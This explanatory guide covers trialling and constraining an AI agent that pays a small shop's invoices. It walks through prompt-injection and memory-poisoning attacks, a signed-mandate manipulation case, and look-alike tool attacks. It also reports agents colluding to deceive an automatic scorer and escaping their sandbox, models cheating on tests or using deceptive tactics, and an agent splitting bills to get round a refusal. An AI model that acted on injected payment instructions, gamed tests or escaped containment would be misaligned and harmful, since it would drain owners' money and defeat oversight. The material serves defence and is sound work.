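The owner can first test the agent without risking any money, using the 648 small invoices (an illustrative figure) in the shop's records for the past year. The owner already knows how each one should have been paid. A simulated payment tool can accept and record the agent's requests and return realistic confirmations without contacting the bank. If the owner rewrites the agent's instructions after seeing its mistakes, the next test needs different invoices, because a good result on the same ones may show only that the new instructions correct those particular mistakes.

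Ordinary invoices are mostly easy, so the owner should add some awkward ones:

- a second copy of an invoice that the agent has already paid
- a bill for ten times the amount of the order
- an invoice from a firm whose name resembles a supplier's
- a payment that returns no confirmation, which tempts the agent to pay again
- an account without enough money, to see whether the agent stops or looks for funds elsewhere

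In most of these cases the agent should stop and ask. The owner should record every attempt that the payment tool blocks, because an agent that tries to use a forbidden account fails the test even if no money would have moved.

NIST warns that tests of AI agents must resist gaming by the models they assess, especially when the agents have flexible tools. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A shop's trial is much simpler, but the owner should still keep the list of correct payments where the agent can't read or change it, and compare the list with the payment tool's own log. The crypto-wallet incident showed that an agent's summary of its work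 is no substitute for that log.

A simulation cannot reproduce everything that banks and suppliers do, so the next stage uses small real sums. The owner might put $1,000, enough for three average invoices at a time, in a separate account with no overdraft or automatic refill, and let the agent pay a few familiar suppliers. The owner checks each payment against the order on the same day, and at the end of the month compares the payments with the suppliers' statements to find bills that the agent missed.

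If that goes well, the owner can raise the balance to $3,000 and include more suppliers, and later let the agent handle all 54 small invoices. It helps to write down the conditions for each step before the trial begins, when the owner is less tempted to explain a failure away. The shop's rule might be that the agent moves to the next step after 54 correct payments in a row, but returns to the simulation after one payment to a wrong recipient or one attempt to get round a refusal.

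The trial should also last long enough to show whether the agent still follows old instructions. Luna wrote its attendance policy near the start and later lost track of it, a failure that a one-week trial would probably have missed. The owner could tell the agent in the first week never to pay a particular supplier before the 20th of the month, then check in the third month whether it still waits.

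These test results describe one version of one model and are only a rough guide to the next, because newer models are sometimes worse. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 again used deceptive tactics that had mostly disappeared in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. A newer model can also behave better. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The owner should ask whether the agent's supplier can switch models without notice, and choose a fixed version where one is available. After a switch, or a major change to the agent's tools or instructions, the owner should test the agent again in the simulation and then with small sums. Reusing the saved invoices and awkward cases makes this much quicker than the first trial.

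### The rule of three

Suppose the agent makes 300 real payments and the owner finds no errors. The agent may still make rare mistakes and just not have made one yet. With no errors in n independent trials, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the 95% upper bound. For 300 payments, that is about 1%.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean run. If each payment has a probability p of being wrong, the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

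(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left-hand side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would get through 300 payments without a mistake only about 4.9% of the time, so a clean run of that length is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

At 54 unapproved payments a month, the illustrative shop would need between five and six months to reach 300.

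| Payments without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time at the shop (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 5.6% | 1 month |
| 150 | 2% | nearly 3 months |
| 300 | 1% | 5 to 6 months |
| 600 | 0.5% | 11 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | more than 4½ years |

Even the 1% bound allows for six or seven wrong payments a year, worth about $1,800 at the average invoice of $278 if nobody caught them. Supporting the earlier assumption of one error in 200 would take 600 payments without an error, or most of a year. By then the model may have changed. Andon Labs was testing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Gray Swan's results in early December included Fable 5.2. An owner who adopts each new version and restarts the count might never reach 600. Replaying all 648 old invoices without an error would take much less time and give a bound just under 0.5%, but that bound would apply only to the agent's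 performance in the simulation.

A trial with one mistake is still useful, but the mistake raises the bound. With one error in 300 payments, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.6%, and with two it is about 2.1%. An owner who fixes the cause of an error and still wants to claim the 1% bound has to start a new count of 300 payments.

The 1% bound assumes that the payments are independent tests. If the same 54 suppliers send nearly identical invoices every month, the sixth month may test little that the first did not. In the extreme case, 300 payments amount to 54 separate tests, and the bound rises to about 5.6%. New suppliers and unusual invoices are more informative than repeats of a routine bill.

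The owner also has to be able to detect the errors. If the checks find only half of all wrong payments, 300 payments with no detected errors support an upper bound of 2% on the error rate instead of 1%. A $10 overpayment and a $1,000 payment to a stranger each count as one error, so a low error rate does not reduce the exposure.

The rule of three does not measure the risk from deliberate attacks, because it assumes that future payments will come from the same mix as those in the trial. An attacker changes that mix by writing an invoice to make the agent fail, and once one works, the attacker can send more like it.

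Suppose a certain kind of false invoice would fool the shop's agent one time in five, but nobody sends one during the trial. The owner sees 300 correct payments and calculates an upper bound of 1% on the error rate. An attacker who then sends ten such invoices has about an 89% chance of getting at least one paid, if each attempt is independent. Another 300 correct payments on ordinary invoices would lower the owner's bound to 0.5% without changing the attacker's chances.

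Including false invoices in the trial helps, but it tests only the attacks the owner thought of. Real attackers try many variations and keep the ones that succeed. Gray Swan pays people to do this in public contests, and its tracker lists one set of results in which 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, got past a model's defences. Even with a success rate that low, an attacker can keep trying if emails cost almost nothing to send.

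## Limiting what an agent may spend

A false invoice may eventually fool the shop's agent, so the owner needs spending limits that still work when that happens. How well they work depends partly on how the owner lets the agent pay.

### Five ways to let an agent pay

The owner could give the agent the shop's existing password or card number, or set up more limited access. The newest option is a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable record of the purchases and payments the owner has authorised the agent to make.

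| Way to pay | What it reveals | What it limits | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | The whole login, including balances, statements and saved payees | Nothing beyond the bank's own limits for the owner | A payment by the owner |
| Card number | The number, expiry date and security code | Spending, up to the card's balance or credit limit | Merchant, amount and date |
| Separate prefunded account | A login to the small account only | The total loss, up to the balance | The agent's payments, apart from everyone else's |
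| Scoped token | A token that works only for certain actions | Amounts, recipients and times, where the provider supports them | That the agent acted for the owner |
| Signed mandate | The terms that each party needs to check | Whatever the owner signed, provided somebody checks it | What the owner allowed and what the agent did |

Sharing a password with an agent reveals more information and limits the agent less than sharing a card number or a scoped token, and some banks forbid it. A card number is easier to replace, and the owner can dispute a wrong charge, but any program that stores the number can try to use it again. Some card issuers offer virtual numbers with their own spending caps, which work more like a scoped token.

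A separate account, such as the one holding $3,000, limits the total loss but doesn't control who receives the money. A token or mandate can, so the options work best together.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

The easiest way to limit an agent's spending is to put the limit in its instructions, such as "never pay more than $1,000". The model will usually comply, but a cleverly written invoice may get it to ignore the limit. If ordinary code compares the amount with the limit instead, the wording of an invoice cannot change the result.

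*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an agent's payments, using the same 48 invented cases for each. The cases covered company treasuries, trade finance, lending and investment. Thirty-six were attacks, eight were valid requests, and in the other four the payment was proper but the service never arrived.

The direct agent had unchecked access to the payment system. With prompt-based rules, the software that ran the agent checked each request before sending it on. Under Authority-Inference Separation, the agent could only propose a payment, and an independent program compared the proposal with the principal's mandate and current policy. If the proposal passed, the program issued a token for that exact payment.

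The token depended on a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. Changing even one digit of the data produces a different hash. The payment software recomputed the hash, refused the payment if the two hashes differed, and accepted each token only once.

| Set-up | Attacks that took effect | Valid requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt-based rules | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
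| Independent check | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The prompt-based rules stopped payments that were too large, used the wrong asset, relied on an expired mandate or lacked an approval. They missed injected instructions, outdated policies, reused approvals and all eight cases in which the recipient or payment route changed after the check. At the shop, a $400 payment might be checked with the supplier's account number but then sent to a stranger's account.

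These all-or-nothing results follow from the experiment's design. Gong and colleagues tested no live language model, and they wrote both the attacks and the defences. In such a test, a system that requires a matching hash will reject every altered payment, and one that never compares hashes will accept them all. The figure of 20 out of 36 therefore does not estimate how often prompt-based rules fail in practice. The zero also does not mean that a real system would stop every attack, since none of the cases involved stolen keys or an attack on the independent program itself.

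The experiment does support a more modest conclusion, that "a component cannot reliably police authority it can also bypass." The shop's agent should therefore never hold the bank credential. A separate checking program should hold it, and if that program breaks down, payments should stop until it works again, except for any the owner makes by hand.

The independent check also handled the four undelivered services better. It kept those cases open for someone to follow up, while the other two set-ups marked them complete once the money was sent.

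### How AP2 handles a purchase

The owner can enforce limits at the shop's end, but a merchant or card company may also want proof that the owner approved a purchase. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to supply that proof. It published the protocol in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the goods, assembles the cart and carries out the purchase.
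- The **merchant** sets the price, signs the cart and supplies the goods.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment and checks that this agent may use it.
- The **merchant payment processor** takes the payment for the merchant.
- The **trusted surface** is a screen, perhaps in a banking app, where the owner reads and approves what the agent proposes.

One company can fill several of these roles. The trusted surface must never rely on a language model, and every check that AP2 requires must run in ordinary code. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the design assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

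Each purchase needs two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent is paying and goes to the credential provider and the payment processor. Either mandate can be closed, which limits it to one exact purchase, or open, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose.

When the owner is present, a purchase works like this:

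1. The agent assembles a cart with the merchant, which signs it to show that it will supply those goods at that price.
2. The agent chooses a card or other means of payment from the credential provider.
3. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. The trusted surface shows them to the owner, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and it then signs both.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a payment token for this purchase.
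5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the cart it signed.
6. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that cart and takes the payment. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the same hash, computed from the merchant's signed cart. Suppose the cart holds paper bags priced at $400. If someone changes the price to $4,000 after the owner approves the cart, the new cart has a different hash and the checks fail. For the same reason, a thief who copies the Payment Mandate cannot attach it to another cart. The matching hashes show that everyone dealt with the same cart, but not that the bags were worth $400.

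### When the owner is absent

When the owner is present, they see the final cart, so the agent mostly saves them time on searching and filling in forms. AP2's specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job.

An owner who will be absent signs open mandates in advance. On Monday, for example, the owner might authorise ten boxes of paper bags from either of two merchants, for at most $400, by Friday. AP2's Checkout Mandate can list the approved merchants and acceptable items, and its Payment Mandate can contain the price limit. Both contain a public key that matches the agent's secret signing key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without that key.

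When the agent finds suitable bags on Wednesday night, it writes the closed mandates and signs them itself. The merchant and the credential provider receive both the owner's open mandates and the agent's closed ones, and compare them. They must refuse the purchase if they do not recognise one of the limits. A merchant that is unsure whether the cart meets the owner's terms can ask the owner to approve it.

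Under an open mandate, the owner approves the limits without seeing the cart. If the agent pays $399 for bags that cost $250 elsewhere, the purchase still satisfies every term. AP2 therefore recommends giving an open mandate the shortest validity period that lets the agent finish the job.

AP2 also has to stop an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. It requires the agent's software to wait for a receipt showing that the first attempt failed before trying again, and to keep those receipts where the language model cannot tamper with them. Credential providers and card networks may also reject duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to. An owner should ask the provider whether it rejects duplicates, because otherwise this limit depends on the agent's own software.

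### What Verifiable Intent adds

Under AP2, the user can sign a mandate with a credential they hold, or the company that provides the agent can sign it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, instead sets out a chain of signatures that begins with the provider of the user's card credential.

| Who signs | What the signature establishes | How long it lasts |
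|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | Which device key belongs to the cardholder | About a year |
| Cardholder | The final purchase, or the limits for a purchase in the cardholder's absence | About 15 minutes for a final purchase; 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| Agent, if the cardholder is absent | The exact cart and payment | About 5 minutes |

Each signed layer names the key that may sign the next one, so a card network can trace a payment back through the agent to the cardholder. The agent's layer has two parts, so the merchant can see the cart and the network can see the payment without either seeing everything. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer presents this record as evidence that cardholders, merchants and banks could use in a dispute. However, the specification leaves it to others to resolve disputes,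 so the record may show what happened without establishing who must pay.

Verifiable Intent also separates limits software can enforce from descriptions it cannot. Software checks the amount, merchant and payee, while product names, brands, colours and sizes are included only for information. If the owner authorised large blue bags, an order for small green ones from the right merchant at the right price might still go through.

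### Where the standards stand

None of this is yet an established standard. In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for passkeys, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that the alliance set up one working group on how agents prove whom they act for and another on payments. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which will review and develop both contributions. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 still has a pre-release version number.

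EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a proposal for shared "Intent Services", where authorised companies could register and look up a consumer's instructions. Its example is a consumer who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase might exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. A merchant that sees only its own sale cannot detect this, so somebody has to keep a running total of the agent's purchases. The framework was still in development on 2 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

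The competing protocols also need to work together. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) describes an effort by the three payment companies to achieve this. Support for AP2 is optional even in UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping through agents, where mandates apply only if both the merchant and the agent's platform have declared support for them.

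The shop's owner can't count on suppliers accepting AP2 mandates soon. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of the protocol when they set out to analyse its security in *Beyond the Mandate*, so they had to build their own. AP2 also began with card payments and left real-time bank transfers for later, while many suppliers email an invoice and expect a transfer. The owner can still write a mandate and have the shop's own checking program enforce it.

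### Splitting a payment

Suppose a fraudster wants to take $5,700 from the shop. One invoice for that amount would exceed the $1,000 payment limit, so the fraudster sends six invoices for $950 each. Even without a fraudster, an agent might split a genuine $5,700 bill into six payments to complete its task if the bank refused the full amount.

Every $950 payment passes the $1,000 limit. The $1,500 daily cap slows the loss by allowing only one such payment a day, but all $5,700 is still gone in six days. A fraudster who knew about the cap could ask for $750 at a time, get two payments through each day and finish in four days.

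The owner could add a further rule to these two limits.

| Added rule (illustrative) | Payments that go through | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, over six days | $5,700 |
| Approved payees only, and the fraudster's account is not on the list | 0 | $0 |
| Approved payees only, and the account is on the list | 6, over six days | $5,700 |
| At most $1,000 per payee in any 30 days | 1 | $950 |
| The mandate expires at the end of the second day | 2 | $1,900 |

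A list of approved payees protects best against strangers, but it doesn't help if a listed supplier overcharges or the agent splits a genuine bill. A cumulative limit per payee then blocks all but the first of the six $950 payments, because the second would bring the supplier's total to $1,900, which is over the limit. The limit doesn't work well without the list, since a fraudster with six bank accounts could collect $950 in each. An expiry date stops the agent from spending whatever remains, so it protects the shop much better on a two-day mandate than on a monthly one.

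All cumulative limits depend on an accurate running total. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the identity company ChainIT, warns that two simultaneous requests can together exceed a limit if both are checked against the same balance. If the shop's agent sent two requests for $800 at the same moment, both might be checked against the full $1,500 and approved, and $1,600 would leave the account. To prevent this, the checking program deducts the first $800 from the day's allowance before the payment is made, and restores it only if that payment fails.

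Renewing or changing a mandate can also accidentally reset the total the agent has spent. The payments company Dakota used to require customers to cancel a mandate and create another to change a limit, which gave the agent a fresh budget without any warning. Dakota now carries the total over, so an agent that has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit has $11,000 left if its principal raises the limit to $20,000. Under the old method, it would have had the whole $20,000.

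### A mandate for the shop's agent

A complete mandate for the shop's agent might contain the following example terms. The "checker" is the separate program that holds the bank credential.

| Term | What the owner signs | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent, identified by its signing key, may act for the shop. It may not pass this authority to another agent. | Checker |
| Purpose | The agent may pay invoices for goods that the shop has ordered and received. | Checker |
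| Source of money | The agent may use only a separate account that opens with $3,000. The account has no overdraft, and only the owner can refill it. | Bank |
| Payees | The agent may pay only the suppliers on the attached list, each at the account number shown there. Only the owner may change the list. | Bank and checker |
| Each payment | At most $1,000. | Bank and checker |
| Each payee | At most $1,000 in any 30 days. | Checker |
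| Each day | At most $1,500 in a calendar day. | Bank and checker |
| Total | At most $16,000 under this mandate. | Checker |
| Evidence | Each invoice must match an order and a delivery record that the agent cannot edit, and may not exceed the order. The agent may pay each invoice only once. | Checker |
| Exceptions | The agent must refer any other invoice to the owner, who may approve that exact payment in the banking app. The agent may not split it. | Checker and owner |
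| Forbidden actions | The agent may not borrow, move money between accounts, sign contracts or order goods. | Bank and checker |
| Period | 1 to 30 January 2027. | Checker |
| Withdrawal | The owner may end this mandate at any time, without giving a reason. | Bank and checker |
| Changes | Only the owner may change or renew these terms. Money already spent still counts towards the limits for each day and each payee. | Checker |
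| Records | The checker must log every request, its decision, the reason and the bank's reply, where the agent cannot alter them. | Checker |
| Doubt | If the checker cannot confirm that a payment meets every term, it must refuse the payment. | Checker |

The $1,000 payment limit is also the shop's approval threshold. A person must agree to any larger payment first, so the six large invoices still go to the owner. The $16,000 total leaves a little room above the $15,000 the shop normally owes on its small invoices.

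The separate account still limits a weekend's loss to $3,000, and no single supplier could receive more than $1,000 of it. To lose $16,000, the owner would have to refill the account five times without noticing anything wrong. The limits are also somewhat inconvenient. Five average invoices come to $1,390, so if six fell due on the same day, one would have to wait or go to the owner. If a supplier sent two $600 invoices in a month, the second would need the owner's approval.

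AP2 v0.2 could express only part of this mandate. Its *Payment Mandate* can restrict the payees, the amount of each payment, the dates and the total budget, but it has no standard cap per day or per payee. It can restrict the agent to one payment a day, which is too few for a shop that pays two or three invoices on a working day. If the 54 small invoices came from 54 suppliers, the owner could sign a separate mandate with a $1,000 budget for each. Together those mandates would allow $54,000 of spending, and nothing would enforce the $16,000 total. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, but a merchant or provider that does not recognise one has to refuse the payment.

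Confusion between dollars and cents is another possible source of error. AP2 defines the limit on each payment in cents, so $1,000 should appear as 100000. But one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents, and the example for the total budget, 1000.00, looks like an amount in dollars. If a program reads one unit as the other, the limit will be 100 times too high or too low. With a $1,000 limit, the owner can catch this by asking the agent to pay a test invoice of $1,001 and then one of $999, and checking that only the larger one is refused.

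### What the mandate still cannot express

The mandate limits amounts and recipients, but it can't cover everything the owner would want the agent to consider. Suppose a supplier delivers cracked jars and the owner complains by phone. A clerk who overheard the call would hold back the payment. The agent would find an order, a delivery record and an approved payee, and would pay. To prevent this, the owner would have to remember to remove the supplier from the list of approved payees.

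Circumstances outside the purchase are also hard to include in a mandate. According to a draft posted at the IETF, which develops internet standards, Verifiable Intent describes the purchase but not outside conditions, such as whether the account has enough money. The draft proposes a new family of limits to cover these conditions. But a basic balance check might not show that the shop will need the same money for wages on Friday. An owner who knows about the wages can keep that money in another account, which is simpler than describing every future bill in a mandate.

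The checker also cannot detect whether the limits were sensible. If the owner types $10,000 instead of $1,000, the checker will enforce the $10,000 limit. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that a blockchain can enforce the authority someone has granted but cannot make that authority legitimate. A second person who reads the mandate before the owner signs it could catch a mistake like this typing error.

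A valid signature also reveals little about how the agent arrived at its proposal. Under AP2, the agent drafts the terms that the owner signs, and it may base them on product pages and messages that outsiders wrote. Aviv and colleagues found that manipulating this material can lead to a properly signed mandate for something the owner never wanted.

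## Protecting a paying agent from manipulation

A signature protects a mandate only against changes made after it is signed, so an attacker who controls what the agent reads before signing can influence the terms without forging anything.

### From a product page to a signed purchase

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with an $80 purchase under AP2. In their example, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for at most $50 while the user is away, so the agent needs open mandates. A second agent compares the draft mandates with the user's request and should alert the user if they differ.

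1. An update to the second agent's instructions lets it accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify.
2. The merchant's product page claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The shopping agent's software copies this into the draft, which now has an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money.
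4. The second agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alert.
5. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50 and presents the extra $30 as headroom. The user sees no warning and approves.
6. The merchant later signs a cart containing the same camera at $80. The agent signs the purchase, and every check passes.

The attack depended on a trusting user as well as a manipulated agent, because the user could have prevented the loss by questioning the $80 limit. Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary code compare the limit with the user's own figure. A merchant's text could still state a price, but it could not justify a higher limit. They also propose that the approval screen reject a mandate with no payee restriction unless the user has explicitly agreed to that. This rule matters for any payment software because, in the example, a blank field removed a safeguard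 without anyone deciding to remove it.

### What the tests of AP2 found

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested the protocol's original version, v0.1, in January. They built a shopping system of four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes, with the user present to approve the purchase. They ran each of three conditions ten times, using invented customer data.

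The agent ranked the shoes sensibly when the product descriptions were honest. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, that product came first in all ten trials. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the effect of the hidden text was harder to isolate.

In the remaining condition, a dishonest customer tried to talk the system into revealing other people's payment details. The system exposed another user's data in two trials and partly attempted to retrieve such data in three more.

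Ten trials are enough to show that the ranking attack worked reliably on this system, but with two leaks in ten trials, the true leak rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The ranking test also did not measure losses, which would depend partly on whether a user was present to see the wrong shoes in the cart and refuse to pay.

Version 0.2 added defences against a different weakness in v0.1, which let someone reuse a mandate or attach it to another transaction. The signatures still do not protect the product pages and messages that an agent reads. Version 0.2 also introduced purchases made while the user is absent.

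Aviv and colleagues then catalogued 48 threats to v0.2 and rated eight of them high. They scored each threat by averaging a conventional security score with a score for agent features, such as autonomy and memory, assuming no extra protection was in place. Manipulating what an agent reads before signing scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the 7.0 threshold for a high rating. Eight outside raters reproduced the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the scores do not depend much on one person's judgement.

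The team demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on its own test system. Besides the camera purchase, it described four attacks in detail.

| What the attacker does | Result | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a pricing tool with a name close to the genuine one | The attacker learns live transaction numbers and uses them to request operations reserved for the credential provider | Tie each tool to one server and make callers sign their requests |
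| Submits another shop's transaction reference to a shared payment platform | The platform hands over a payment token belonging to that shop's customer | File each token under the shop it belongs to |
| Answers the agent's search for a merchant with a look-alike address | The session falls back to v0.1 and loses the newer defences | Accept only an exact match |
| Uses a stolen card and writes the accompanying risk information | The payment skips an extra identity check | Accept risk information only from an authorised signer |

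These four attacks mostly exploit weak identity checks in ordinary software, so even a model that ignored every injected instruction would not stop them all. The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how common they would be in a commercial system. The team proposed design fixes but did not measure how well they work.

### False memories

Many agents save notes between sessions to remember a customer's preferences or past work. An attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to save a false record. For example, the shop's agent might read an attacker's email in January and save a note that a supplier has changed banks. When a genuine invoice arrives in February, the agent retrieves the note and prepares a payment to the attacker's account. The February invoice contains nothing suspicious, and the owner may have deleted the January email.

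Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, carried out such an attack on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building cryptocurrency agents. They sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord containing a fake conversation history followed by a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When a user on the social network X later asked it to transfer cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the attackers' address, because it used the same memory for both services.

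The team then tested four language models on simulated cryptocurrency tasks. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked on the strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time. The researchers put the false records directly into the agents' memory, so the 55.1% doesn't account for how hard it would be for an attacker to get them saved there.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that agents stored malicious records in 98% of attempts on average, and that the records later took effect about 60% of the time. The exceptions were mostly memory systems that rewrite information before saving it, because the rewriting sometimes removed the attacker's instructions.

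*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single poisoned tool result through long series of tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The planted text caused at least one harmful action in a later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. After the researchers refined the text with another model, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%.

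A long history of harmless conversations made the attacks less effective, because the agent had many other records to retrieve instead of the planted one. In that test, harmful behaviour appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But with the same memory system, 45.2% of runs included at least one harmful action. An owner who checks only a few payments could easily miss an attack that affects one task in twenty.

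Planted instructions do not reliably lose their effect with time, either. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested five models on 101 attacks in settings that included bank transfers and online shopping. Attacks that had to work within the same session succeeded 22.9% to 60.0% of the time. Attacks that planted false memories succeeded less often, at 8.3% to 52.8%, because the agent had to save the instruction and later act on it. Once an instruction was saved, though, its effect did not steadily decline over five further sessions. The researchers repeated a follow-up request closely related to the saved instruction, so an agent with more varied work would probably act on it less often.

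### What a low success rate means

Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports July results from a test that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. They succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. On a single attempt, the success rate was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

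The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result for agents that use a web browser: no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% on similar scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September system card, reports a further improvement in newer models.

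Even 0.5% is a worrying rate if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 independent attempts has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, it is about 33%.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack may also resist similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows how large the difference can be, with results for up to 100 attempts on an older model.

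| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula therefore overstates the risk in these tests, and the error grows with the number of attempts. Its estimate is still sensible for planning, because an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the average in these tests.

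How an agent connects to other software also affects how easily it can be manipulated. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is a good reason to give the shop's agent a narrow payment tool instead of letting it click through the bank's website.

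The owner can also reduce the number of manipulation attempts that reach the agent by letting it read only invoices from known suppliers' addresses. This blocks most strangers' emails, although an attacker can still break into a supplier's mailbox. The shop's checker could suspend the agent after refusing a payment to an unknown account. This would stop an attacker from learning through repeated near-misses, though attempts that the model ignored would not trigger a suspension.

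### Keeping outside text away from decisions

A simple defence is to put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This stopped Patlan and colleagues' basic attack on ElizaOS, in which the attacker asked the agent for money in a reply on X, but it did not stop their false-memory attack. The model still processes the hostile text and could still act on it.

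A stronger design separates reading from deciding. At the shop, one model could read the invoice and fill in a form with only three fields: supplier, invoice number and amount. The program that decides whether to pay would receive only the form, so a paragraph in the invoice about a new bank account would not reach it. An attacker could still get a false amount into the form, so the checker compares the amount with the order.

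The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Gong and colleagues' independent check blocked every attack, but their experiment used no live model. Debi and colleagues recommend checks outside the model, as do Aviv and colleagues, but neither group measured how well such checks work. The design's drawback is that useful information may not fit the form. If a supplier writes that half the order is missing and offers a discount, the agent cannot consider the offer, so the owner has to deal with it.

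The shop's fixed list of payees works even when a prompt injection completely fools the model, because the checker will not pay a new account number on the agent's request alone. This protection holds as long as the agent cannot edit the list.

A fixed list is inconvenient when a supplier really does change banks. The owner has to confirm the new account number, preferably by calling a phone number already on file, and payments to that supplier wait until then. With 54 regular suppliers, this should be a small burden. But a fixed list could make an agent useless for trading cryptocurrency with strangers. Patlan and colleagues similarly note that wallets that can receive money but not send it are safer but of little use for trading.

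### Protecting the agent's memory

Starting a fresh session for each invoice prevents hidden text in one invoice from directly affecting the next, but it does not clear saved memory. Yang and colleagues started every task with a fresh conversation, and planted instructions still returned through the memory system.

The shop's agent could work without saved memory. It would receive the owner's instructions, one invoice and the matching order, and discard its notes after each payment. This would be less convenient for the owner, because the agent would not learn that a certain supplier often sends duplicates or prefers payment on Fridays. The owner would have to add any such rule to the written instructions. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

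If the agent needs a memory, the owner can try to protect it. Xu and colleagues tested two measures on three models. The first was an instruction to the model to treat its saved notes with caution. In the second, the surrounding software marked the notes as untrusted. The percentages below combine attacks through saved memory and scheduled tasks. The figures in brackets show the change in how well the agent did its legitimate work.

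| Model | No defence | Told to be cautious | Notes marked as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 0% (−9.3 points) | 3.0% (+6.2 points) |
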